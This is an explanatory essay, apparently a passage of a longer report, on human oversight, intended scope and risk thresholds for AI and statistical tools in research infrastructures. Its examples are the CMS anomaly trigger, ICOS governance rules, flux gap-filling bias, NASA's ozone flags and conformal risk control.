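The score doesn't reveal how unusual is unusual enough. CMS therefore works backwards from the number of events it is willing to keep. If *R* is the number of events per second that the algorithm may select, physicists look for the decision threshold *t* at which

40,000,000 × (share of ordinary collisions with a score of at least *t*) = *R*

They can estimate the share from events the detector recorded at random. In 2024 AXOL1TL ran with five thresholds at once. *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL* (Quinnan, 2025) lists the target rate for each. The last column below is calculated from a rate of 40 million collisions a second.

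| Threshold | Target rate (events per second) | Share of collisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Very loose | 1,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Loose | 400 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nominal | 200 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Tight | 100 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Very tight | 10 | 1 in 4,000,000 |

Measuring the rate of such rare events takes a lot of data. A random sample of 20 million collisions contains about 100 above the nominal threshold, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 10 percent. The same sample would contain only about five above the very tight threshold.

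CMS stores events that score above the nominal threshold in a reduced format and fully reconstructs those above the very tight threshold. It also masks part of the selection and uses that part only for monitoring.

*Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) describes simpler test models that work on the same principle. The developers set each model's cut to keep one in 400 ordinary events, the reduction the whole Level-1 trigger must achieve.

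A fixed rate limits how much storage and computing the algorithm uses. It also protects the rest of the experiment, since an algorithm that suddenly selected everything would crowd out events selected by other rules. It doesn't limit how many interesting events the algorithm misses, and nobody can calculate that number for a kind of particle nobody has thought of.

### What people at CMS do oversee

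People chose the training data, the inputs and the five rates. Before AXOL1TL could affect any data, they ran it on a test crate, a copy of the global trigger that receives the same live input but cannot make the detector save anything. They also checked that the chip's scores matched those of a software emulation bit for bit. A mistake at this stage would not have lost any data, so the test crate was perhaps the most valuable part of the oversight.

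ATLAS, the collider's other large general-purpose detector, has been even more cautious with its own anomaly trigger, GELATO. According to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, GELATO runs at one event per second in the first trigger stage and 0.1 in the second, compared with targets of 500 and 10. ATLAS is still studying how to reach the target rates.

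Once the algorithm is running, people at CMS monitor the rates. Gandrakota shows them in a time series for June 2024, in which they stay stable. The rates can rise without any new physics because the score increases strongly with pile-up, the number of proton collisions that happen at the same moment. More pile-up means more objects and more energy, which make an event look more anomalous even when it contains nothing new. A physicist therefore has to work out whether a rising rate reflects only more intense beams. The CMS Collaboration concludes that the algorithms need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining, and credits the fixed rates with making it practical to run them in a live detector.

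Nobody reviews individual decisions, even afterwards. A person checking one event per second without stopping would need more than 120 years to review the four billion events that the two algorithms selected in 2024. Almost 740 million of these, or about 18 percent, were events that no other Level-1 algorithm would have kept, and reviewing them alone would take more than 23 years. Reviewing events one by one would also achieve little, because particle physicists draw conclusions from the statistics of large samples.

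The detector records a random sample of events whatever their score, so physicists can see some of what the trigger discards. This sample shows them typical discarded collisions, but it will almost never include a process that happens once in a billion collisions, and the anomaly trigger is there to catch processes that rare.

### Does this count as oversight?

Under the narrow definition, most of this work is performance monitoring and engineering, so AXOL1TL would have very little human oversight. But Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as influencing it, so a physicist who raises a threshold because the rate is climbing probably qualifies as overseeing it. Under the wider definition, the trigger has substantial systemic oversight but no real-time oversight of individual outputs. In the older vocabulary, people are in command of AXOL1TL and on the loop, but cannot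 be in the loop.

Judged by the four conditions, the physicists have causal power over future events but not over those already lost. They know a great deal about the rates and the events they keep, and much less about the events they lose. Their self-control and intentions seem unproblematic, since they don't have to watch individual collisions and they want the experiment to work.

CERN requires people to validate both the functioning and the outputs of AI. The functioning of AXOL1TL easily meets this requirement, thanks to the test crate, the emulation and the monitoring. Its outputs meet it only if physicists may validate them in bulk, as they did by finding the Z boson among the selected events. The principle would be clearer if it specified the level at which people have to validate. ICOS avoids this difficulty because its first sentence on oversight applies to any "use" of AI. A trigger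 that runs for a year is one use, and people can oversee it as a whole.

The trigger's decisions are irreversible, which could be seen as a reason to have a person make them. But the Level-1 trigger also contains 141 purpose-built algorithms whose decisions are just as irreversible, and requiring a person to approve every discarded collision would have made this kind of physics impossible before anyone used machine learning in it. With AXOL1TL, however, physicists can no longer read the rule. If a conventional algorithm keeps events whose jets have a total momentum above a certain value, they know what it discards, whereas they have to test a neural network to find out. The CMS Collaboration found that its neural networks tend to select crowded, energetic events, which the other rules mostly collect already. The need to find this out by testing is a reason to test more before and during the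 run, but it doesn't make reviewing single events any more feasible.

*Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* proposes triggers that adapt in real time. People at CMS currently choose the target rates and thresholds, but with such triggers, software would do part of that work. People could still be in command if they set in advance how far the software may move a threshold and when it must stop and call someone.

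### Who answers for a use

Many people in the large CMS collaboration watch the trigger, but a station scientist who uses a classifier or a chatbot may be the only one who knows it is in use. It therefore matters whether anyone is assigned to oversee it.

GÉANT, which links Europe's national research and education networks, has the clearest arrangement. In the project guidelines presented in Rzaca's *AI Guidelines for the Project*, each use of AI has a named Human Oversight Owner who approves it, monitors it and can intervene or stop it. The owner is thus in command and on the loop. Project participants and the leaders of work packages, the units that make up the project, record each use in an AI Use Register, with its purpose, owner, tool, data categories, data sources, risk level and the measures against that risk. They must also report incidents, and should consult the project's data protection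 coordinator early when personal data are involved.

The owner's authority to stop a use is causal power in the sense of Sterz and colleagues. The guidelines do less for knowledge, since they only encourage participants to build and run training. They also leave open whether the owner may be the person who uses the tool. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to fill both roles, and a small team may have no alternative. But someone who has built a classifier and wants to publish with it is not well placed to judge when to switch it off. The register has a field for the level of risk but none for an error limit, so an owner could have full authority to stop a use without an agreed point at which to do so.

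Naming two overseers is not necessarily safer than naming one, because each might rely on the other and neither take responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they tried out their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers.

ICOS doesn't name anyone to oversee a particular use of AI. It asks each organisation in the network to evaluate the AI systems it uses and to give employees access to training. It also wants problems reported to the consortium's Director General, but doesn't specify who has to report them. ACTRIS has a better second channel because its Central Facilities must report regularly to a committee, even when nobody has noticed a problem. But this requirement doesn't mention the national stations. The committee would learn of a faulty filter at a station only if a Central Facility spotted it in the data or someone at the station reported it.

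The ICOS rule covers "any risks and problems", so following it literally would also overwhelm the Director General. If each of the nearly 180 stations sent one report a month, an office of 24 people would receive more than 2,000 a year, or eight or nine every working day. In practice, most small problems will probably never be reported outside the station.

### Stations that belong to national institutes

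The reporting lines are least clear where most of the work happens. Suppose the invented station replaces its gas analyser, and a technician is the first to notice that the classifier, which was trained on data from the old one, has begun to miss faults. The host institute employs the technician, owns the computer and can switch the classifier off the same day. But under the ICOS policy the report goes to the Director General, who cannot give the technician orders.

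If the classifier runs at a central processing facility, the problem is reversed. The people who can change the program may never have seen the station, while the technician, who knows that the inlet leaks in frosty weather, cannot change it. Each might assume that the other is checking.

The host institute may have its own AI policy and a person responsible for it. ICOS allows for such additional rules but does not specify whether they or its own rules take precedence. If the institute considers a monthly check sufficient and ICOS later asks for a weekly one, the technician receives conflicting instructions from two organisations, only one of which is their employer.

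ICOS could solve much of this by borrowing from GÉANT in the practical guidelines it has announced. Whichever organisation runs the program would name one owner for each use, preferably someone other than the developer, and give that person written authority to stop it. A copy of the register entry would go to the consortium so that the Director General would know whom to call. The entry would take perhaps an hour to fill in for a classifier that decides which CO2 readings enter the public record. This procedure would be excessive for a translated email, so ICOS would have to exempt trivial uses or let one entry cover all of them.

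## Intended scope: the tasks and data for which a use is approved

A named owner can stop the station's classifier for exceeding its approved use only if the limits of that use are written down. ICOS requires staff to write down these limits in advance, when they define the "intended scope" of a use.

The intended scope is easily confused with two other limits. The *intended purpose*, a term the AI Act also uses, is what the developer or seller designed the system to do. The *tested range* is the data on which somebody has measured how well it works. Suppose a company sells a classifier for "quality control of greenhouse-gas measurements" and has tested it on readings from lowland stations between April and October. A mountain station that runs it in January is within the intended purpose but outside the tested range. The station's staff have to set the scope because only they know where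 and when the classifier will be used.

A cautious scope stays within both of the other limits. Scientists often use tools for purposes their makers didn't intend. A scope can allow this, but the staff then have to do the testing that the maker didn't do.

### Two scope statements

The table shows what a scope statement could look like for the station's classifier and for a language-model assistant in the same office. All the details are invented.

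| | Station classifier | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flag hourly CO2 readings that may be faulty, so that a person can examine them | Write code that plots or reformats published station data; correct the English in reports |
| Inputs | Hourly CO2 value, air temperature, air flow through the inlet | Published data, the user's own code, text without confidential content |
| Instrument or version | The analyser fitted in March 2025, with the inlet at 50 metres; classifier version 1.2 | The dated model version that staff tested in September 2026 |
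| Period and circumstances | November 2026 to October 2027, at −5 to 30 °C | Until March 2027, or until the vendor changes the model |
| Excluded uses | Other gases, other stations, correcting or deleting readings | Deciding which readings to reject, calculating values for the record, supplying references |
| Cases outside the scope | A person examines the reading; the raw value stays in the archive | Staff do the task themselves or ask for a new approval |

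A scope is too vague if nobody can name a case that falls outside it. "Data quality control" is too vague because it covers almost anything the station does with its readings. The entry on the assistant's inputs follows partly from ICOS's ban on sharing non-public information with externally hosted AI services.

The excluded uses matter because existing uses tend to lead to new ones. A colleague might count the classifier's flags to estimate how often the inlet leaks. That estimate could be too high or too low, because the flags include false alarms and omit the faults that the classifier missed. Someone could just as easily go from using the assistant to plot readings to asking it which ones to drop.

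Either system may keep running when it leaves its scope. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists two false assumptions: that automated systems will operate only under the expected conditions, and that they will hand unusual cases to a person. It calls for safeguards against systems operating beyond their intended function, since an operator's knowledge of the limits is not enough. For the classifier, such a safeguard needs a way to calculate whether a reading is in scope.

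### Measuring the distance from the training data

A temperature limit is a simple check, but it treats each input separately. The training data may include many readings with warm air and many with weak inlet flow, but none with both.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, proposed a measure that considers all the inputs together. They developed it for environmental maps, where a model trained on data from a few sampled places predicts values for a whole continent. Their *area of applicability* is the part of the map where the error measured in cross-validation still applies on average. In cross-validation, developers divide the training data into groups called folds and test the model on each fold after training it on all the others.

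The calculation starts with the distance between two cases *a* and *b*:

d(a, b) = √( Σ [ wⱼ × (aⱼ − bⱼ) / σⱼ ]² )

The sum runs over all inputs *j*. Dividing by the standard deviation σⱼ puts temperatures and flows on a common scale, and the weight *w*ⱼ is higher for inputs that matter more to the model. The *dissimilarity index* of a new case is its distance to the nearest training case, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training cases. An index of 0 means the model has trained on an identical case. An index above 1 means the new case is further from the nearest training case than two training cases are from each other on average.

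For example, the classifier's training data might be reduced to four readings with two inputs, combining a temperature of 5 or 15 °C with an air flow of 7 or 9 litres a minute. The population standard deviations are then 5 °C and 1 litre a minute. With weights of 2 for temperature and 1.5 for flow, the 10-degree difference in temperature becomes a distance of 2 × 10 / 5 = 4, and the 2-litre difference in flow becomes 1.5 × 2 / 1 = 3. The four readings form the corners of a rectangle with sides of 4 and 3 and diagonals of 5. The six distances between them are 4, 4, 3, 3, 5 and 5, with an average of 4.

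A new reading at 10 °C and 7 litres a minute is 5 degrees from the nearest training readings, a distance of 2, so its index is 2 / 4 = 0.5. A reading at −10 °C with the same flow is 15 degrees from the nearest training reading, a distance of 6, so its index is 6 / 4 = 1.5.

To find the cut-off, the developers calculate the index of each training reading as if it were new, using the nearest reading in a different fold. If every reading is its own fold, the nearest neighbour is always 3 away, so all four readings have an index of 0.75, which is the cut-off. With this cut-off, the reading at 10 °C is in scope and the frosty one is not.

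With real data the index varies between training cases. Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint put the cut-off at the 95th percentile. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule now in use, which takes the highest index after removing outliers. Outliers are values above the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If these percentiles were 0.20 and 0.40, any value above 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.70 would be an outlier.

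### How far to trust the calculation

In one of Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted an invented quantity between 0 and 1 across Europe from 50 sampled points. Cross-validation gave a typical error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The model's uncertainty, measured by disagreement among the trees, was a poor substitute for the index because it did not match where the predictions were wrong.

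These simulations make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the inputs almost completely determined the answer. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track error less closely where the inputs explain less of the answer.

The result also depends on how the developers choose the folds. If the two cold readings in the example form one fold and the two warm ones another, the nearest reading in a different fold is 4 away and the cut-off rises from 0.75 to 1. This widens the scope but makes the test harder, because the classifier has to judge cold readings after training only on warm ones. When Meyer and Pebesma simulated clustered sampling points, random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area, whereas leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039 and a larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was roughly right for its own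 area.

It is a mistake to approve a model for a large area on the basis of a low error that doesn't hold across that area. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) maps the number of plant species across South America from clustered surveys. The estimated error was 24 species with random cross-validation folds and 33 with folds that imitated the distances over which the model has to predict on the real map. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reports that even these folds underestimate the error when the model has to extrapolate, and that the estimate is more accurate when the map is limited to the area of applicability.

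Another weakness is that the index depends on a single neighbour, so one stray training reading from a frosty night could bring every similar night into scope. Schumacher and colleagues therefore also count how many training cases lie within the cut-off distance. In simulations, they found that predictions tended to be better where the count was higher.

The station could calculate the index for every new reading and send those above the cut-off to a person, even if the classifier labels them sound. Jakub Nowosad gives similar advice for maps in *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* (Thinking in spatial patterns, 2026), which summarizes a review he wrote with Meyer and others. He recommends identifying the areas outside the limit and masking them, or at least telling users about them. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes related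 tests, based on the density of the training data, used by researchers who model materials atom by atom.

The station cannot compare inputs with a commercial language model's training data, because it has no access to that data. The assistant's scope therefore has to be based on a list of tasks that staff have tried out. For the classifier, the index compares only inputs. A reading that a leak has raised by 5 ppm still has plenty of close neighbours in the training data, so being in scope does not make it correct.

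### A standard method that failed in the north

A well-documented failure of scope in ICOS's field involves a statistical method simpler than most AI. Flux towers measure the exchange of CO2 between an ecosystem and the air every half hour, but instruments fail and still air makes many measurements unusable. On average, 68 percent of the half-hourly values are missing from FLUXNET2015, a global collection of tower data. Scientists have to fill these gaps before they can calculate how much carbon a forest absorbs in a year.

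The usual method, marginal distribution sampling, replaces a missing value with the average of values measured around the same time under similar sunlight, temperature and humidity. An earlier comparison of 15 gap-filling methods had ranked it among the best and concluded that gap-filling had only a modest effect on the annual total. That comparison covered only forests within a 20-degree band of latitude, but FLUXNET and ICOS adopted the method for their standard data products, including those from sites much further north.

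In *A widely-used eddy covariance gap-filling method creates systematic bias*, Vekuri, Tuovinen and colleagues (2023) tested the method on 882 years of data from 141 sites in the northern hemisphere. They treated measured values as missing, filled them in and compared the results with the measurements. At high latitudes, the filled daytime values were clearly biased towards too little CO2 uptake.

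Nobody knows the true annual total for a year with gaps, so this did not show how large the error in that total would be. The researchers then used a neural network to generate complete artificial years of data for ten sites in Finland and Sweden, all north of 60°N, and added realistic noise. They removed 30, 50 or 70 percent of the values, filled the gaps and compared the resulting annual total with the known one.

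The standard method underestimated carbon uptake or overestimated emissions in 29 of the 30 combinations of site and gap level. With 70 percent of the data missing, the median error at a site ranged from 3 to 17 grams of carbon per square metre per year. The largest single error was 42 grams. Vekuri and colleagues cite an average uptake of 17 grams a year for boreal and tundra regions, so a bias of this size can matter a great deal there. Extreme gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, had median errors between −4 and 2 grams.

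The bias arises because northern sites have far more hours of weak sunlight than strong sunlight, so the "similar" values used to fill any gap include more dim hours than bright ones. Suppose a value is missing at a light level of 300 watts per square metre, where the forest really absorbs 9 units of CO2. The method averages twelve dimmer half-hours with an uptake of 8 and six brighter ones with an uptake of 10, giving (12 × 8 + 6 × 10) / 18 = 8.7, which is too low. Vekuri and colleagues reduced the bias by averaging the dim and bright values separately, then averaging the two results, which gives exactly 9 in this example.

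The dissimilarity index would probably have missed the problem, because each northern half-hour has close neighbours in the data, but too many of them lie on one side. A written scope that limited the method to forests in the tested latitudes would have been more useful, because someone processing data from Lapland would have had to notice that the data fell outside it. A scope that mentioned only vegetation type would not have helped, since seven of the ten northern sites were forests.

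ICOS and FLUXNET had good reason to use one method everywhere, because different methods would have created artificial differences between sites. But the filled values are also used in other models. *Evaluating modeling approaches for estimating net ecosystem exchange in Canadian peatlands* used the same method at 21 sites, where between 15 and 77 percent of the half-hourly data were missing, and trained and tested its models partly on the filled values. Any bias in those values would affect both the training and the test, so the test could not reveal it.

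### Drift and new approvals

A use can also drift out of scope because the instrument changes, even if everyone works as before. When the station replaces its analyser, the new one may have a different noise pattern from the one on which the classifier trained. An existing instrument can also change. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that two ozone instruments on NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite degraded within a year of its launch in October 1978 because of contaminants on their optics. An international panel judged them unfit to measure the small changes in ozone that scientists then expected.

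Seasonal drift is more predictable. If a classifier is trained on data from April to October, November may be the first time it has to process data recorded during frost. Staff can plan for this by testing it on a full year of data.

Changes to a hosted language model are harder to notice because the vendor can alter the model or its hidden instructions without changing the displayed name. A request that produced correct code in September may produce different code in October. Staff can ask for a fixed, dated version if the vendor offers one. They can also give the assistant the same twenty test tasks every month and compare its answers with the ones they approved.

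ICOS wants organisations to evaluate their AI systems "actively and steadily" but does not name any event that ends an approval. Reasonable triggers for a new approval at the station would be:

- staff replace, move or substantially repair the analyser or the inlet;
- the developer retrains the classifier, or the vendor changes the language model;
- someone wants to use the output for a new purpose or at another station;
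- the share of readings outside the tested range rises;
- a control chart shows a change that nobody can explain.

A new approval does not have to take long. When staff replace an analyser with another of the same model, they could run both instruments side by side for a few weeks and check that the classifier classifies their readings the same way.

A control chart plots a routine count against limits for its normal variation. Suppose the classifier flagged 3 percent of readings during its test period. In a month of 720 hourly readings, the expected number of flags is 720 × 0.03 = 21.6. If the readings are independent, the standard deviation is √(720 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 4.6. The limits are usually three standard deviations either side of the expected value, here 7.9 and 35.3. Staff would therefore investigate any month with fewer than 8 flags or more than 35.

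A month with only 4 flags may mean that the classifier no longer detects faults from the new analyser. People are more likely to ignore the lower limit than the upper one, because a low count looks like good news.

Real faults are not independent, because one leak can spoil every reading for two days. The count then varies more than the formula allows and the chart gives false alarms, so the limits should be based on the variation between past months once enough months have been recorded. The chart is also slow to show small changes. If the share of flags falls from 3 to 2 percent, the expected count is about 14, well inside the limits, and several years could pass before a monthly count falls below 8. Staff should also look for long runs of months below the average.

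### The ozone hole: legend and record

NASA's ozone data show what a sudden rise in flags can reveal and how people can misread it. According to a popular story, a NASA satellite recorded the Antarctic ozone hole before anyone reported it, but the software discarded the low values as errors. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a page for statistics teachers, notes that people often use the story as a cautionary tale about outliers.

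In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Pukelsheim (1990) tried to find out whether NASA's software had really thrown away low ozone readings. He printed a reply from Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters said the software never threw data away. It flagged values below 180 Dobson units (a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick) because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. He traced the story to a colleague who had given a wrong answer on the television programme NOVA.

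The values fell below 180 units in October 1983. NASA was processing its data about nine months late, so the team first saw them in mid-1984, as a sudden increase in flags. The team suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, and looked for a ground measurement for comparison. The only Antarctic station whose data it could get, at the South Pole, reported a normal 300 units. That figure was wrong because the observations there had used the wrong wavelengths, so the comparison made the satellite's correct readings look faulty.

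Better data from the South Pole in October 1984 confirmed the low values, and in December the team submitted a summary to a conference. Scientists from the British Antarctic Survey published their own discovery in *Nature* in May 1985, three months before the conference.

The flags marked the limit of the method's scope as well as values that seemed implausible. Bhartia and McPeters explain that the software calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The totals in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 units, and the software could not reliably process values far outside that range. The team later extended the scope by extrapolating new profiles from those for 200 and 250 units. The resulting maps were slightly inaccurate but showed the ozone hole.

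Joseph Farman, who led the British work, gave a less favorable account of NASA's performance. In an oral history that a reader quotes on the website RealClimate, he said that about 70 percent of one October's data was flagged and that nobody was looking at it. McPeters had his team's reputation to defend, so his version deserves some caution. But the conference summary predated the *Nature* paper, and Farman thought that NASA had known by about January 1985. The two men therefore agree that NASA found the low values before the British published theirs, but disagree about how closely anyone had been watching the flags.

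The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who reconstructed the episode for RealClimate, mainly blames poor communication between research groups. In October 1983, one of Farman's colleagues wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values over the British station, but the letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets and did not manage the satellite instruments.

### Can limits hide a discovery?

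The legend is false, but the worry behind it is legitimate. People set limits based on what they have already seen, so a new phenomenon will tend to fall outside them along with the faults. In October 1983, for example, important ozone readings were flagged as possibly wrong.

Wider limits would not have solved this. If NASA had flagged only values below 100 units, the software would still have lacked suitable profiles for 150 and would have produced doubtful numbers without warning.

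Flagging values for review and keeping them is better than deleting them. NASA could recalculate its October data because it had stored them. But if a flagged value is left out of every map and average, people who use only those products are no better off than if it had been deleted, at least until someone reviews it.

Someone must therefore review the flags together. A single reading of 170 units was more likely to be an error than a discovery, and a careful reviewer who judged readings one at a time might have rejected them all. But the pattern didn't fit an instrument fault, because the values were low over Antarctica and normal elsewhere. At the invented station, forty flags in one month could come from a leak or smoke from a distant wildfire, and the reviewer can tell which only by comparing the flags' timing with the weather and with neighbouring stations.

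None of this helps when a facility cannot keep the data or samples it rejects, such as most collision data at CMS or a discarded flask of air. If the scope proves too narrow in these cases, staff can change it only for future measurements.

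## Acceptable risk thresholds: how a limit is chosen and what it implies

The scope defines which readings the station's classifier may classify, but not how many it may get wrong. ICOS wants staff to set "acceptable risk thresholds" for this, but doesn't specify what a threshold measures. People use the word "threshold" for at least three different quantities.

### Harm, error rate and score

*Tolerated harm* is the damage people are willing to accept, measured in units that matter to whoever uses the result. Staff at the invented station might decide to accept missed faults as long as they raise the whole record's average by no more than 0.02 ppm.

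A *tolerated error rate* limits how often the AI may fail. Suppose 200 of 10,000 readings are faulty, each fault adds 5 ppm, and missed faults may raise the average by at most 0.02 ppm. Missing 40 faults raises the average by 40 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.02 ppm, so the classifier may miss at most 40 of the 200 faulty readings, or 20 percent.

The *decision threshold*, the score at which the classifier flags a reading, then has to be set so that misses stay below 20 percent in tests. Tolerated harm and tolerated error rate are both risk thresholds as the ICOS clause uses the term, while the decision threshold is only a program setting.

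Staff who record only the setting lose track of its purpose. If a new kind of leak adds 10 ppm instead of 5, the tolerated error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, even though the level of harm people accept has not changed.

The limit also needs to specify the period over which harm is averaged. Twenty missed faults raise the average of the fourteen-month record by 0.01 ppm, but if all twenty occur in one month of 720 readings, they raise that month's average by 20 × 5 / 720 = 0.14 ppm. A modeller who works with monthly values would then face a much larger error than the fourteen-month average indicates.

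### The cost rule

Staff can also choose the decision threshold directly by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that a reading is faulty, C_false the cost of flagging a sound reading, and C_missed the cost of letting a faulty one into the record. Flagging is a mistake only if the reading is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Flagging is cheaper when

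p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed fault costs nine times as much as a false flag, the cut is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to express the harm in euros. If it takes a person five minutes to check a sound reading, the ratio of nine treats a missed fault as equivalent to 45 minutes of wasted work. (Checking a faulty reading also takes five minutes. Strictly, then, the fault does 50 minutes' worth of harm, minus the five that the station saves by not checking.)

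The calculation also works backwards, so any cut *t* implies that a missed fault is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false flag. A cut of 0.01 implies a ratio of 99, and a cut of 0.5, the default in much classification software, implies that the two errors are equally bad. A station that keeps the default therefore treats a wrong number in a public climate record as no worse than five wasted minutes, and I doubt many scientists would defend that if they saw it written down.

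However, nobody can measure the nine, because the harm depends on what users do with the data. The harm also varies between faults. A leak that spoils two days may matter more than 48 scattered errors.

The cut that best balances missed faults against false flags can still break the limit on errors. If the classifier missed 25 percent of the faults at a cut of 0.10, staff who tolerate only 20 percent would have to lower the cut and check more readings, or concede that a missed fault is worse than nine false flags. If they don't have time to check the extra readings, the classifier is not good enough for the job.

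### Calibration

The cost rule assumes that a score of 0.10 means a 10 percent chance of a fault. A classifier is *calibrated* if every score matches the actual chance of a fault in this way. To test this, staff could check 500 readings with scores close to 0.10, of which about 50 should be faulty. If 100 are faulty, the classifier understates the risk, and readings with a true 10 percent chance of a fault have scores below 0.10. Staff can correct this by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed fault rates, using readings the classifier was not trained on.

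A program can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it gave every reading at the station a 2 percent chance of being faulty, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 200 of the 10,000 readings are faulty. But with a threshold of 10 percent, it would flag nothing and miss all 200.

Calibration also depends on how common faults are. Suppose staff repair the inlet and the share of faulty readings halves to 1 percent. If the remaining faults look like the old ones, the odds that any given reading is faulty also roughly halve. A reading that had a 10 percent chance of being faulty before the repair (odds of 1 to 9) now has a chance of about 5 percent (odds of about 1 to 18). Without recalibration, the classifier keeps flagging readings that the cost rule would now let through.

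### What the station's limit implies

Suppose that at the chosen cut the classifier catches 90 percent of the faulty readings and flags 3 percent of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 474 flagged readings (38 percent) are faulty. Another 20 faulty readings are among the 9,526 that were not flagged (0.21 percent). If the reviewer rejects all 180 flagged faulty readings, the remaining 20 raise the average by about 0.01 ppm, which is half the tolerated harm.

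If each false flag takes five minutes and each missed fault takes 45, the classifier's false flags take 24.5 hours and its missed faults 15, for a total of 39.5 hours. The total would be 150 hours if it flagged nothing and about 817 if it flagged everything. So a classifier can still be well worth having when most of its flags are false.

The 38 percent depends on the number of faults as well as on the classifier. The next table changes only the number of faults, keeping the catch rate at 90 percent and the false-flag rate at 3 percent.

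| Faulty readings in 10,000 | Flagged readings | Share of flags that are faulty | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 474 | 38% | 20 |
| 100 | 387 | 23% | 10 |
| 50 | about 344 | 13% | 5 |
| 10 | about 309 | 3% | 1 |

The number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all readings are sound in every row. A rule that at least a third of flags must be genuine would therefore penalise the station for repairing its inlet, since rarer faults mean fewer genuine flags. A limit on the share of faults among unflagged readings has the opposite weakness, since a poor classifier can meet it when faults are rare. The catch rate is a better basis for a limit because it doesn't depend directly on how common faults are, but staff can estimate it only if they also check some unflagged readings.

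### A guarantee and its small print

A catch rate measured on a few dozen known faults may simply be lucky. *Conformal risk control*, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds a safety margin for this. Staff need *n* test cases that the classifier has not seen in training. For each setting λ, they calculate the average loss R̂(λ) over these cases. The loss in a single case lies between 0 and a maximum *B*, and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. They then choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

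n / (n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss in the next case is then at most α.

At the station, the test cases are known faults, a missed fault is a loss of 1 and a caught fault a loss of 0, so *B* is 1. A lower decision threshold is more cautious. If the classifier misses *m* of the *n* known faults, the condition becomes

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Staff count the next faulty reading as a miss in advance. With 99 known faults and a limit of 10 percent, the classifier may therefore miss at most nine of them, because the assumed miss brings the total to 10 out of 100.

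Staff set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score among the 99 known faults, so nine fall below it. The classifier misses the next faulty reading only if that reading ranks among the ten lowest of all 100. If it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, the chance of a miss is 10 in 100.

The margin is large when test cases are few. With eight known faults and no misses, the formula gives 1/9, or 11 percent. No threshold based on those eight faults can therefore meet a limit of 10 percent, and staff have to check everything. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 known faults with no misses.

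The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. For any one set of 99 faults, the true miss rate will typically be within about three percentage points of 10 percent. The guarantee also applies to faulty readings as a group, so the classifier could miss 5 percent of the faults in summer and 40 percent during frost and still comply.

The one-in-ten limit depends on the assumption that the next faulty reading is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which statisticians call exchangeability. Drift violates this assumption, for example when a new analyser produces fainter faults that rank near the bottom, and the classifier then misses more than one in ten. The formula does not reflect this increase because it uses only the old cases.

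The assumption can also fail on the first day, because the known faults are the ones somebody noticed, which are probably easier to detect than the rest. They may also come from very few incidents, since two or three long leaks can produce 99 faulty hours. Staff could use one reading per leak and add artificial faults to fault-free data, but how realistic those faults are depends on the people who design them.

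### One false alarm a month

The LIGO detectors in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan measure gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that pass through the Earth after events such as the merger of two black holes. When neutron stars merge, they can also emit light that fades within seconds to days, so the collaboration that runs the detectors sends public alerts to help astronomers point their telescopes in time.

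Several computer searches analyse the data in parallel. Each search gives every candidate a *false-alarm rate*, the rate at which noise alone would produce a candidate at least as convincing. The table gives the limits for the period that began in April 2024, as set out in *Data Analysis*, a chapter of LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's guide for alert users. "Mergers" are collisions of black holes or neutron stars, and "bursts" are short signals of any other shape.

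| Alert | Limit for each search | Expected false alarms from all searches | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low significance | Two a day | Up to ten a day for mergers, four a day for bursts | None |
| Significant, mergers | One in six months | One a month | Normally within 24 hours |
| Significant, bursts | One in three years | One a year | Normally within 24 hours |

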